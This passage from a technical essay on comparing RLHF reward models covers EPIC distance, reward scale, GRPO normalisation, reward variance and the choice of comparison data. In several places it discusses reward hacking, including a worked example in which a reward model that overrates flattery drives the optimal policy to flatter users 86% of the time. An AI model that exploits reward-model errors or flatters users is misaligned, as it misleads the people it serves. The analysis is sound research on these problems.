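The EPIC distance between any two of these rewards is zero, but the three policies give the best response 27%, 53% and 97% of the time. The third policy is close to the limit of always giving the best response, which would mean a KL of 1.61.

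EPIC therefore counts too many rewards as equivalent. Kim and colleagues' formula for all rewards with the same KL-optimal policy allows shaping but has no free scale factor. For whole responses, if $r$ and $\lambda r$ had the same KL-optimal policy, $(\lambda - 1)\,r(x,y)$ would have to be the same for every response $y$ to a given prompt $x$. So either $\lambda = 1$ or the reward model gives all responses to the same prompt the same score.

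Without the penalty, EPIC's notion of equivalence applies again, and scale affects only training speed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work has dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. It warns that dropping it with a learned reward model risks reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the model's errors.

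### A distance that keeps the scale

At a fixed $\beta$, it makes sense to measure the distance between two rewards by subtracting one from the other, although Skalse and colleagues criticise this measure for control tasks. Multiplying a reward by a thousand puts it far from the original, and the larger reward does train a different policy. If we multiply the scores (0, 1, 2) by 0.01 and by −0.01, the KL-optimal policies give the third response 20.3% and 19.7% of the time. The two rewards rank the responses in opposite orders, but the distance between them should be small because both leave the reference policy almost unchanged.

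For a fixed $\beta$, then, one can centre both rewards within each prompt, subtract, and take the root mean square. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the standard deviations of the centred rewards over the coverage distribution, and $D$ the Pearson distance between them. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar r_A - \bar r_B)^2\big] = (s_A - s_B)^2 + 4\,s_A s_B\,D^2$$

The first term is the mismatch in scale, which EPIC discards, and the second contains everything that EPIC measures. For the scores (0, 1, 2) and (0, 4, 8), with responses drawn from the reference policy, the standard deviations are 0.78 and 3.12. $D$ is zero, so all of the 2.34 difference comes from the first term. Dividing this difference by $\beta$ expresses it as a shift in the policy's log odds.

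### What a unit of reward means

In a control task, the designer can choose the units of reward freely. In Bradley-Terry training, the loss determines the scale, though not the offsets, because a score difference is the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. For a pair on which labellers prefer the first response 73% of the time, multiplying correct scores by four raises the predicted probability to 98%. The ranking accuracy stays the same, but the average loss on such pairs rises from 0.58 to 1.09, so training would bring the scale back down.

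At $\beta = 1$, the KL-optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by the labellers' preference odds. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by the preference odds raised to the tenth power. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the closed form as a logarithmic opinion pool, a standard way to combine probability distributions by taking their weighted geometric average. The reference policy has weight 1, and a distribution proportional to $e^r$ has weight $1/\beta$. Multiplying the reward by $\lambda$ multiplies the second weight by $\lambda$.

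The reward scale depends on the labellers' consistency as well as on how much better one response is. Suppose two teams of labellers have the same tastes, but a careful team picks the better response 88% of the time and a hurried team 73%. The fitted score differences are then about 2 and 1. At the same $\beta$, the two reward models produce different policies even though the teams agree about which response is better. If labellers agree perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so the scale depends on when training stops. The same can happen in DPO, which fits a reward implicitly. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fisch and colleagues, which found that DPO's implicit rewards overfit and tend towards infinite size.

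### Standardising rewards and tuning β

One can reply that a single overall factor is only a nuisance, because developers remove it anyway. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source PPO implementations that score whole responses first standardise the score. They subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation $s$, and only then subtract the KL penalty. The KL-optimal policy for the standardised reward is proportional to

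$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{s\,\beta}\right)$$

so dividing the reward by $s$ is the same as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. In the three-response example, $s$ is 0.78 for the scores (0, 1, 2) and 3.12 for (0, 4, 8). After standardisation with these values, both lead to the policy (0.12, 0.26, 0.62), and the factor of four no longer matters.

Normalising the reward makes its overall scale irrelevant only if the division comes before the KL penalty is subtracted. *REINFORCE++* (2025), a training method without PPO's separate value network, also normalises, but it subtracts the penalty first and then divides the result by one standard deviation for the whole batch. This divides the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so their balance doesn't change. Multiplying the reward model's scores by four therefore still trains the same policy as dividing $\beta$ by four.

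Standardising over a batch can also turn harmless per-prompt offsets into a difference in scale. Suppose a reward model scores three responses 9, 10 and 11 on one prompt and −11, −10 and −9 on another. The standard deviation of all six scores is 10.0, but only 0.82 once the offsets are removed. Standardising with the offsets therefore makes the effective KL coefficient 12 times larger than standardising without them, and the policy hardly moves. Subtracting each prompt's average before computing the standard deviation prevents this.

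Developers can also deal with scale by adjusting $\beta$. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), early implementations of PPO for language models adjusted the penalty during training to reach a target KL divergence, while most modern ones keep the penalty fixed. With a target KL, rescaling the reward doesn't change the optimal policy. As $\beta$ varies, the KL-optimal policies form a curve that starts at the reference policy, and rescaling only changes which $\beta$ corresponds to each point. In the example, the policy on this curve with a KL of 0.32 is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) for all three sets of scores.

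Researchers can trace this curve without any training. For each test prompt, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 responses from the reference policy and weights them by the exponential of the scaled reward. It then calculates the KL divergence and the average ground-truth reward at each scale.

The reply is therefore sound, and EPIC can leave out the overall scale, when someone compares reward models at equal KL or tunes $\beta$ separately for each. Scale does matter when a team replaces its reward model but keeps the old $\beta$ and uses raw scores. If the new model's scores are twice as spread out, the team has also halved the KL penalty relative to the reward.

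### Scale that differs from prompt to prompt

A single factor can't fix everything. Suppose two reward models give these centred scores to three responses on each of two prompts:

| Reward model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| B | −1, 0, 1 | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |

The models rank every pair of responses in the same order, and their scores have a correlation of 1 on each of the two prompts. When we pool the six centred scores, the sum of products is 2.2 and the sums of squares are 4 and 2.02, so the correlation is $2.2/\sqrt{4 \times 2.02} = 0.77$ and the Pearson distance is 0.34.

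At a fixed $\beta$, the pooled figure is the better guide. If the reference policy produces all three responses equally often and $\beta = 1$, training on A raises the probability of the best response to prompt 2 to 67%, while training on B raises it only to 37%. Using $\beta = 0.1$ for B makes it match A on prompt 2, but raises the probability of the best response to prompt 1 from 67% to more than 99.99%. Dividing each model's scores by their pooled standard deviation doesn't help much either, because it enlarges B's scores by a factor of 1.41 relative to A's, which is too much for prompt 1 and far too little for prompt 2.

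Under the Bradley-Terry model, A predicts that labellers will prefer the best response to prompt 2 over the worst 88% of the time, and B predicts 55%. Either figure could be plausible, because people agree more about whether a sum is correct than about which of two poems is better. New comparisons on prompt 2 would show which model is right, provided that one checks the predicted percentages as well as the ranking.

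Some training methods deliberately vary the reward's scale between prompts. Matrenok and colleagues study pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. They show that training for pass@k with a KL penalty gives the same optimal policy as ordinary training in which each prompt's reward is multiplied by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. For $k = 4$, the multiplier is 2.9 on a prompt with a success rate of 10% and 0.004 on one with 90%. This concentrates training on hard tasks. The correlation between the original and rescaled rewards, computed separately for each prompt, would still be 1, so it would not reflect the change.

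### GRPO divides by each prompt's own spread

In one widely used algorithm, the scale of each prompt largely drops out. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeekMath, two language models trained for reasoning. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses from the current policy and replaces each reward $r_i$ with an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

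The division doesn't affect the KL penalty, which is a separate term. The advantages are the same for $r$ and for $a(x)\,r + f(x)$, for any positive, prompt-dependent factor $a(x)$. If a group contains all three responses to prompt 2, A and B both yield advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. GRPO would train the same policy with either reward model, so for GRPO the per-prompt correlation of 1 is right and the pooled 0.77 is misleading.

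Vojnovic and Yun analyze the policy that GRPO converges to. They show that, for large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards amounts to using a KL coefficient of $\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation under the trained policy for a given prompt. As the policy concentrates on one response, $\sigma$ shrinks and the penalty weakens. GRPO's penalty also behaves like a KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, so the final policy doesn't exactly follow the exponential form, even with an adjusted $\beta$.

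The consequences are large when scores are close together. For a prompt with two possible answers and large groups, Vojnovic and Yun prove that GRPO gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, however small the gap in scores. At $\beta = 0.04$, which they cite as the default in a popular training library, this bound is 99.8%. If the gap is 0.04 and the reference policy gives the higher-scoring answer 10% of the time, the standard KL-optimal policy at the same $\beta$ would raise that to only 23%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.04 means that labellers prefer the higher-scoring answer 51% of the time. With GRPO, a difference that labellers can barely detect, or that is only noise in the reward model, has the same effect as a difference of 10.

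Dividing by the standard deviation discards even more information when groups are small. In a group of two, the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the lower gets −1, so only the sign of the difference survives. With groups of two, the scores (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 10) therefore train the same policy. A group of three does distinguish them, and the second set gives advantages of −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports the same loss of information for pairs and finds that the distortion in larger groups varies irregularly with group size. In one test with groups of four and a bonus for diverse answers, dividing by the standard deviation moved the calculated end point of training from 0.875 to 0.686. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695.

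*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before GRPO's division changes the objective by an amount that depends on each prompt's KL divergence. *REINFORCE++* avoids this because it uses a single batch-wide divisor, which is nearly constant.

### How much the division matters in practice

Most experiments on this question use right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates that, when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is large, the KL divergence from the starting policy to the optimal one is about $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$ with raw rewards. It is therefore 5.3 times as large for a problem solved half the time as for one solved 5% of the time. With rewards standardised per prompt, the divergence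 is about $1/(2\beta^2)$ for both problems.

Standardisation therefore shifts the training signal towards very easy and very hard problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate from the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that the share of the signal from these extremes rises from 13.9% to 24.7%.

The effect on final accuracy has been modest. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, compared dividing per prompt, dividing by one global figure and not dividing. Per-prompt division did best with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but at 7 billion the three were statistically indistinguishable. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without the division and 52.6% in a run with it, a gap about as large as the one between the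 first two runs. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, replaced the per-question divisor with a running average over all questions and also found a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

These results leave the question open for learned reward models. In a group of eight right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two useful groups by a factor of at most about 1.5. A learned reward model has no such limit, and its scores could easily be ten times as spread out on one prompt as on another, as in the example of A and B.

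Developers can keep differences in reward scale between prompts by not dividing by the group's standard deviation, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO. Ackermann and colleagues use a version of it. Vojnovic and Yun show that subtracting the group's mean without dividing gives the ordinary reward term multiplied by $1 - 1/G$, where $G$ is the group size. Bay and Yearick note that the learning rate can absorb this constant, but they don't consider the KL penalty. With a penalty, the constant raises the effective $\beta$ by 14% for groups of eight.

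The choice of distance therefore depends on the algorithm that will use the reward model:

| Training procedure | Changes to the reward that leave the target policy the same | Matching comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\beta$, raw scores | A shift for each prompt | Root-mean-square difference of centred rewards, divided by $\beta$ |
| $\beta$ tuned to reach a given KL | A shift for each prompt and one positive factor overall | Pooled correlation of centred rewards |
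| GRPO with large groups | A shift and a positive factor for each prompt | Correlation computed within each prompt, then averaged |
| GRPO with groups of two | Any change that keeps the ranking within each prompt | Share of response pairs that both models rank the same way |

The second row compares reward models using EPIC applied to whole responses. The within-prompt correlation in the third row has a practical drawback, because it gives prompts where a reward model's scores are nearly equal, and differ mostly by noise, the same weight as prompts where the scores are far apart.

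## Reward variance and the speed of training

Training would reach the KL-optimal policy if it ran for long enough. Developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts, so two reward models with the same KL-optimal policy can produce different language models if training is slower with one of them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow whenever a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly.

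They measure this with the reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the policy gives to one prompt. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Ranking accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are and on how likely the policy is to generate each response. A reward model may score sensible answers far above gibberish, but that gap adds nothing to the variance if the policy never generates gibberish.

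### Why a small spread slows training

Policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, repeatedly move the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the average reward fastest. The simplest possible policy has one adjustable number for each response, its logit, and the response's probability is proportional to the exponential of the logit. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the gradient for the logit of response $y$ is

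$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score under the policy. If three responses have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores 0, 1 and 2, the gradients are −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26. With scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 the ranking is the same, but each gradient is a hundred times smaller. In general, the length of this gradient vector is at most the square root of the reward variance.

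The argument needs more care for a real language model because its responses share parameters. Razin and colleagues split the responses by whether their scores are within a threshold $c$ of the average. Those outside the threshold have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$ by Chebyshev's inequality, so they contribute little to the gradient. Those within it contribute little because their scores are close to the average. Setting $c$ proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$ balances the two contributions, and the whole gradient is then at most a constant times $\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$.

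A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. A ball near the top of a smooth hill hardly moves at first and then speeds up. So Razin and colleagues also bound how fast the variance can grow. If $V$ is the variance of the penalised reward, averaged over the training prompts, then

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le 24\,L^2 J^2\, V^{4/3}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length of a response and $J$ measures how strongly the network's outputs react to a change in its parameters. Integrating this shows that $V$ can't take off before time $1/(8L^2J^2V_0^{1/3})$, where $V_0$ is its starting value. At the start the policy equals the reference policy and the penalty is zero, so $V_0$ is simply the average reward variance. The time $t_\gamma$ that the average reward on a prompt needs to rise by $\gamma$ therefore satisfies

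$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{V_0^{1/3}}$$

where $C$ depends on $\gamma$, $\beta$, $L$ and $J$. The bound applies to the rise in any reward, including the ground-truth reward that the reward model stands in for. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. For the simple policy with one logit per response, the exponent is −1/2 instead of −1/3, so a hundredfold reduction is enough for the same delay.

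This is only a lower bound, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The bound is also loose because $C$ includes a division by $8L^2$, which is about two million for responses of 512 tokens. It shows how time scales with variance but can't predict how long a run will take. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. $J$ could also grow during training, which would weaken the bound.

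### Two consequences for choosing a reward model

Training can therefore be slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an almost completely inaccurate one. To prove this, Razin and colleagues construct an accurate model that places the scores of all responses, in the right order, within an interval of width $1/T$. The ground-truth reward then takes a time at least proportional to $T$ to rise by $\gamma$, and $T$ can be arbitrarily large. Their inaccurate model gives a score of 1 to a single excellent response, and low scores in the wrong order to all the others. With 1,000 possible responses, its ranking accuracy is at most 0.2%. Yet if $\beta$ is small enough, the same rise takes a time at most proportional to one over the excellent response's initial probability.

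The other consequence is that the best reward model depends on the initial policy. Suppose a programming task has two excellent solutions, one in Python and one in Haskell. One reward model scores the Python program 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for the Haskell program. The initial policy writes the Python program 30% of the time and the Haskell program 0.01% of the time. The reward variance is 0.84 under the Python model and 0.0004 under the Haskell model, and the Python program's logit initially rises about 2,100 times faster under its model than the Haskell program's logit does under the other. For a policy that usually writes Haskell, the Haskell model would be the better choice.

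### The experiment with Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, fine-tuned on demonstrations. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ranked responses, and relabelled all the preference data with ArmoRM, a strong reward model that served as the ground truth.

They trained five reward models, using on-policy response pairs for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the training prompts. The on-policy pairs were sampled from the initial policy, and the rest came from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth model from ArmoRM itself by reducing the differences between its scores without changing the ranking. To put all the models on the same scale, they sampled 10 responses to each of 500 prompts, then normalized each model's scores by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over these 5,000 responses.

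| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a policy gradient method, using a KL coefficient of 0.05. For each prompt, they drew two responses and used the difference between their scores. As the theory predicts, the accurate reward model with low variance raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (each half a pass through the prompts), even training on ArmoRM itself was slower than training on one of its imitations.

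As training continued, however, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models, and could fall as the policy learned to exploit their errors. Policies trained with accurate models also stayed closer to the initial policy, with a lower KL divergence at the same ground-truth reward. An accurate but slow reward model can therefore look worse in a comparison at equal training time but better in one at equal KL.

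After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward, while on-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.28. The average of reward variance and accuracy (on-policy and off-policy combined) did best, at 0.94. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, in three versions:

| Experiment | Variance and gain in the training reward | Variance and ground-truth gain | On-policy accuracy and ground-truth gain | Variance with accuracy and ground-truth gain |
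|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, demonstrations from UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, a different ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Reward variance is quite a good predictor of how fast the training reward rises, but a much weaker predictor of the ground-truth reward. The correlation of 0.83 is the highest of the four, and each is based on only six reward models. With so few points, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98.

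The first experiment also gives little evidence about the separate effects of variance and accuracy, because the two have a correlation above 0.99 across the five trained reward models in the table. The negative correlation between accuracy and the gain comes from the sixth model, which the team designed to be accurate but to make training slow. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy need not correlate negatively with the gain for other sets of reward models. In the version with demonstrations from UltraFeedback, the trained models differed in accuracy (57% to 70%) but hardly in variance (0.69 to 0.76), and neither measure predicted the ground-truth gain well.

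Another complication is that the scores were normalised to give each reward model a total variance of 1 over the 5,000 responses. This total is the sum of the variance within prompts and the variance between prompts' average scores, so the reward variance in the table is the within-prompt share. ArmoRM's share is 0.256, meaning about three quarters of its variance comes from differences between prompts' average scores. These differences increase the number its scores are divided by, so the KL penalty was effectively about 1.6 times heavier for ArmoRM than for the model trained on 100% on-policy pairs.

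Razin and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on Pythia-1B by dividing each reward model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance. All the reward models then start with the same average variance, so the theorem gives the same bound for each. The original variances still correlated 0.94 with the gain in training reward, but only 0.28 with the gain in ground-truth reward. Something besides average variance must explain the remaining differences, perhaps how evenly the variance is distributed over the prompts.

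### Different policies, different reward models

Razin and colleagues tested whether the best reward model depends on the policy, using four public reward models and six initial policies. The table shows the gain in ground-truth reward after two epochs, with each reward model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark of ranking accuracy, in brackets.

| Initial policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
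|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

The best-performing reward model changes from policy to policy, although some gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. In GRPO repeats of the three smaller cases, the four reward models were indistinguishable on Llama-3.2-1B.

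High reward variance doesn't guarantee a large gain in ground-truth reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the policies trained with it gained the most on its own scores, but because of its poor accuracy, little of that gain appeared in the ground-truth reward.

Variance doesn't explain the best results very well either. On Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B narrowly did best despite having the lowest variance of the four (0.405), although two of the others were just as accurate on-policy. On Pythia-2.8B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B had slightly higher variance and slightly higher on-policy accuracy than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B but produced a smaller gain (0.131 against 0.167). So the experiment supports the claim that a reward model can't be judged apart from the policy, but it doesn't show that reward variance is enough to pick the best reward model.

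### When a scale-invariant distance misses the problem

EPIC ignores scale, so dividing all scores by 1,000 makes the reward variance a million times smaller but leaves the distance between the original and rescaled rewards at zero. Normalising the scores removes this problem, and optimisers can also hide its effect on training. Razin and colleagues used Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so uniformly smaller gradients don't lead to much smaller steps.

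Their accurate, low-variance model is a different case. To build it, they multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts and left the other half alone. The factor differs from prompt to prompt, so a pooled distance doesn't ignore it. If ArmoRM's centred scores are equally spread out, on average, in the two halves, the centred correlation between the two models is

$$\rho = \frac{\tfrac12\,(1 + 0.001)}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(1 + 0.001^2)}} \approx 0.71$$

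and the Pearson distance is 0.38. A correlation computed within each prompt and then averaged would be 1, and ranking accuracy is 100%, so neither of these would detect the change.

A distance can detect a difference between reward models without predicting its effect on training. One can roughly convert the trained models' accuracies into distances by assuming that scores are normally distributed and equally spread on every prompt. An on-policy accuracy of 66.0% corresponds to a correlation of 0.48 and a distance of 0.51, and an accuracy of 58.7% to a distance of 0.60. By this estimate, the low-variance model is closer to the ground truth than any of the five trained models, even though less accurate models raised the ground-truth reward faster.

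The choice of responses affects the distance even after normalisation. By the same conversion, the model trained without on-policy pairs is 0.37 from the ground truth on UltraFeedback's own responses, and the model trained on 100% on-policy pairs is 0.55 from it. On responses from the initial policy the order reverses, with distances of 0.60 and 0.51 respectively. Someone who compared the models only on UltraFeedback's responses would prefer the first, which has half the reward variance of the second. Razin and colleagues found that models like it, accurate off-policy but not on-policy, train policies poorly and tend to cause reward hacking.

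The Python and Haskell models are an extreme example of this. Suppose the ground truth gives both programs a reward of 1 and everything else −1. If the comparison includes the two programs equally often, the reward models are equally far from the ground truth. If it instead uses responses from the policy that mostly writes Python, the distance is 0.01 for the Python model and 0.70 for the Haskell model.

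These cases also need different remedies. GRPO divides by the spread of scores for each prompt, so it would cancel the factor of 0.001 in the low-variance model. It can't help the Haskell model much, because a group of eight responses contains the Haskell program less than 0.1% of the time. In all other groups the scores are identical, so there are no differences to rescale.

### Which policy a reward favours, and how fast training gets there

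Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, object that existing measures for comparing reward functions ignore how a reward function affects policy gradient training. A defender of EPIC can reply that this is deliberate. Gleave and colleagues objected to the rollout method partly because it does not distinguish a bad reward from failed training, and they designed EPIC to ignore shaping, which can speed up learning without changing the optimal policy.

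There is a good case for treating the questions separately, because training speed depends on the initial policy, the algorithm and the learning rate as well as the reward model. Speed also doesn't matter for every use of a reward model. Best-of-N sampling, for example, involves no training. It draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, whatever its variance.

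A developer who stops after a few epochs gets the policy that training has reached by then, not the optimal one. Speeding up training with a slow reward isn't always easy. Multiplying the scores by a constant also multiplies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples, and when Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, the trends didn't change. They suggest sampling more responses per prompt, or training reward models to leave larger gaps between good and bad responses.

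*ReDit* (2025) draws a more doubtful lesson from the theorem. It adds random noise to rewards to increase their variance, and reports faster training and better results. Noise with a mean of zero doesn't change the expected reward of any response, so it doesn't change the exact gradient either. Razin and colleagues' theorem is about real differences between responses, so it can't explain why added noise would help.

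The KL penalty makes it harder to separate the speed of training from the policy that a reward favours. On half of the prompts, the low-variance model's scores are 0.001 times ArmoRM's. With $\beta = 0.05$, a gap of one unit in ArmoRM's normalised score then multiplies the KL-optimal odds between two responses by about $e^{0.001/0.05} = e^{0.02}$, an increase of 2%. With the full scores, the factor would be $e^{20}$. The low-variance model's optimal policy on these prompts is therefore almost identical to the reference policy, and longer training wouldn't help. Its poor result is due partly to speed and partly to what it rewards, and the pooled distance of 0.38 reflects the second part.

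The run on ArmoRM itself is better evidence about speed, because the ground truth can't rank the wrong responses higher, though the run's heavier effective penalty may account for some of the delay. It makes sense for developers choosing a reward model to report the reward variance under the initial policy alongside the distance, which takes little extra work because both can be computed from the same sampled responses.

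## Which prompts and responses to compare on

A distance between two reward models is an average over some set of prompts and responses, so it doesn't reflect disagreements about text outside that set. For control tasks, Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that spreads broadly over plausible transitions and leaves out impossible ones. To test their method, they built a reward function called Mirage, which equals the true reward in a maze except near one spot far from the usual routes, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 per episode, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

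The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from an agent moving at random and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert. The random agent rarely gets round the wall to the spot, and the expert heads straight for the goal. The distance was 0.397 on transitions from a mixture of the two, which gets round the wall and then strays. The distances for the four ordinary learned rewards varied by less than a factor of two across the three distributions, and their ranking stayed the same.

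### Random text

Random actions cover a maze broadly with little compute, because an agent that moves at random still passes through real positions. The equivalent for language is drawing every token at random. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens, and almost none of them is a sentence. Preference data contain no such strings, so nothing in training determines how a reward model scores them. Correlating two reward models on random strings therefore mostly measures how they extrapolate to noise. Scoring every vocabulary token as a one-word response is feasible, but one-word responses are also unlike most answers.

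Mixing random strings with sensible answers can hide how much two models differ on the sensible ones. Suppose two models' scores for sensible answers are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 1, and both models score gibberish 5 points lower on average, with the same spread. If half the sample is gibberish, the correlation is 6.25/7.25 = 0.86 and the distance is 0.26, so the models look similar only because both give gibberish lower scores. Random text is easy to generate and can reveal that a model gives high scores to nonsense, but it is of little use for comparing how models score natural responses.

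### Preference datasets

A preference dataset is also free, and its human labels can show which of two disagreeing models is right. But training produces kinds of text that the dataset hardly contains. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained assistants on a dataset in which about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. With three of their five reward models, the share of lists rose to roughly half during training. In a summarisation task, summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. A comparison on these datasets would give little weight to how reward models score lists and long summaries.

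The responses in a dataset also often come from language models other than the policy. In the assistant dataset, they came from a model with 52 billion parameters, while the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. This difference can change which reward model looks better. Razin and colleagues found that the reward models that were most accurate on dataset responses were not the most accurate on the policy's own responses.

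### Samples from the reference policy

Sampling from the reference policy requires generating text but no training. In principle these samples contain everything needed to compare KL-optimal policies, because a KL-optimal policy only reweights the reference policy's responses. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this to predict the result of training on one reward $r$ as measured by another reward $r'$:

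$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r'] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r'] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r',\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right)$$

One can estimate the right-hand side from reference samples scored by both models. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N sampling came close to the calculated limit, while PPO and GRPO achieved substantially less reward at the same KL divergence.

The same weights, $e^{r/\beta}$, can turn a correlation on reference samples into an estimate of the correlation on the KL-optimal policy's responses. The difficulty is that a small sample can miss the responses that matter. In this example, model A overrates answers that flatter the user:

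| Response | Reference policy | Score from A | Score from B | KL-optimal policy for A, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 59.9% | 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| Good answer | 40% | 1 | 1 | 11.6% |
| Flattery | 0.1% | 5 | −1 | 86.1% |

On responses from the reference policy, A and B have a correlation of 0.93 and a distance of 0.19. On responses from the KL-optimal policy for A, the correlation is −0.95 and the distance is 0.99. A sample of 16 reference responses has a 98% chance of containing no flattery, in which case A and B look identical. More generally, reweighting $m$ samples can't represent a policy whose KL divergence from the reference exceeds $\log m$, which is 2.8 for 16 samples and 9.0 for 8,192.

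### Similar reward models under optimisation

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models that appear interchangeable differ. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, making 25 reward models per task. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the models for summarising Reddit posts averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out preferences, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

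Each reward model then picked the best of $n$ summaries from the same policy. Models with different pretraining seeds chose the same summary 78% of the time when $n$ was 2, but only 26% when $n$ was 64. Part of this drop occurs because a larger set gives two slightly different models more chances to disagree about the best summary.

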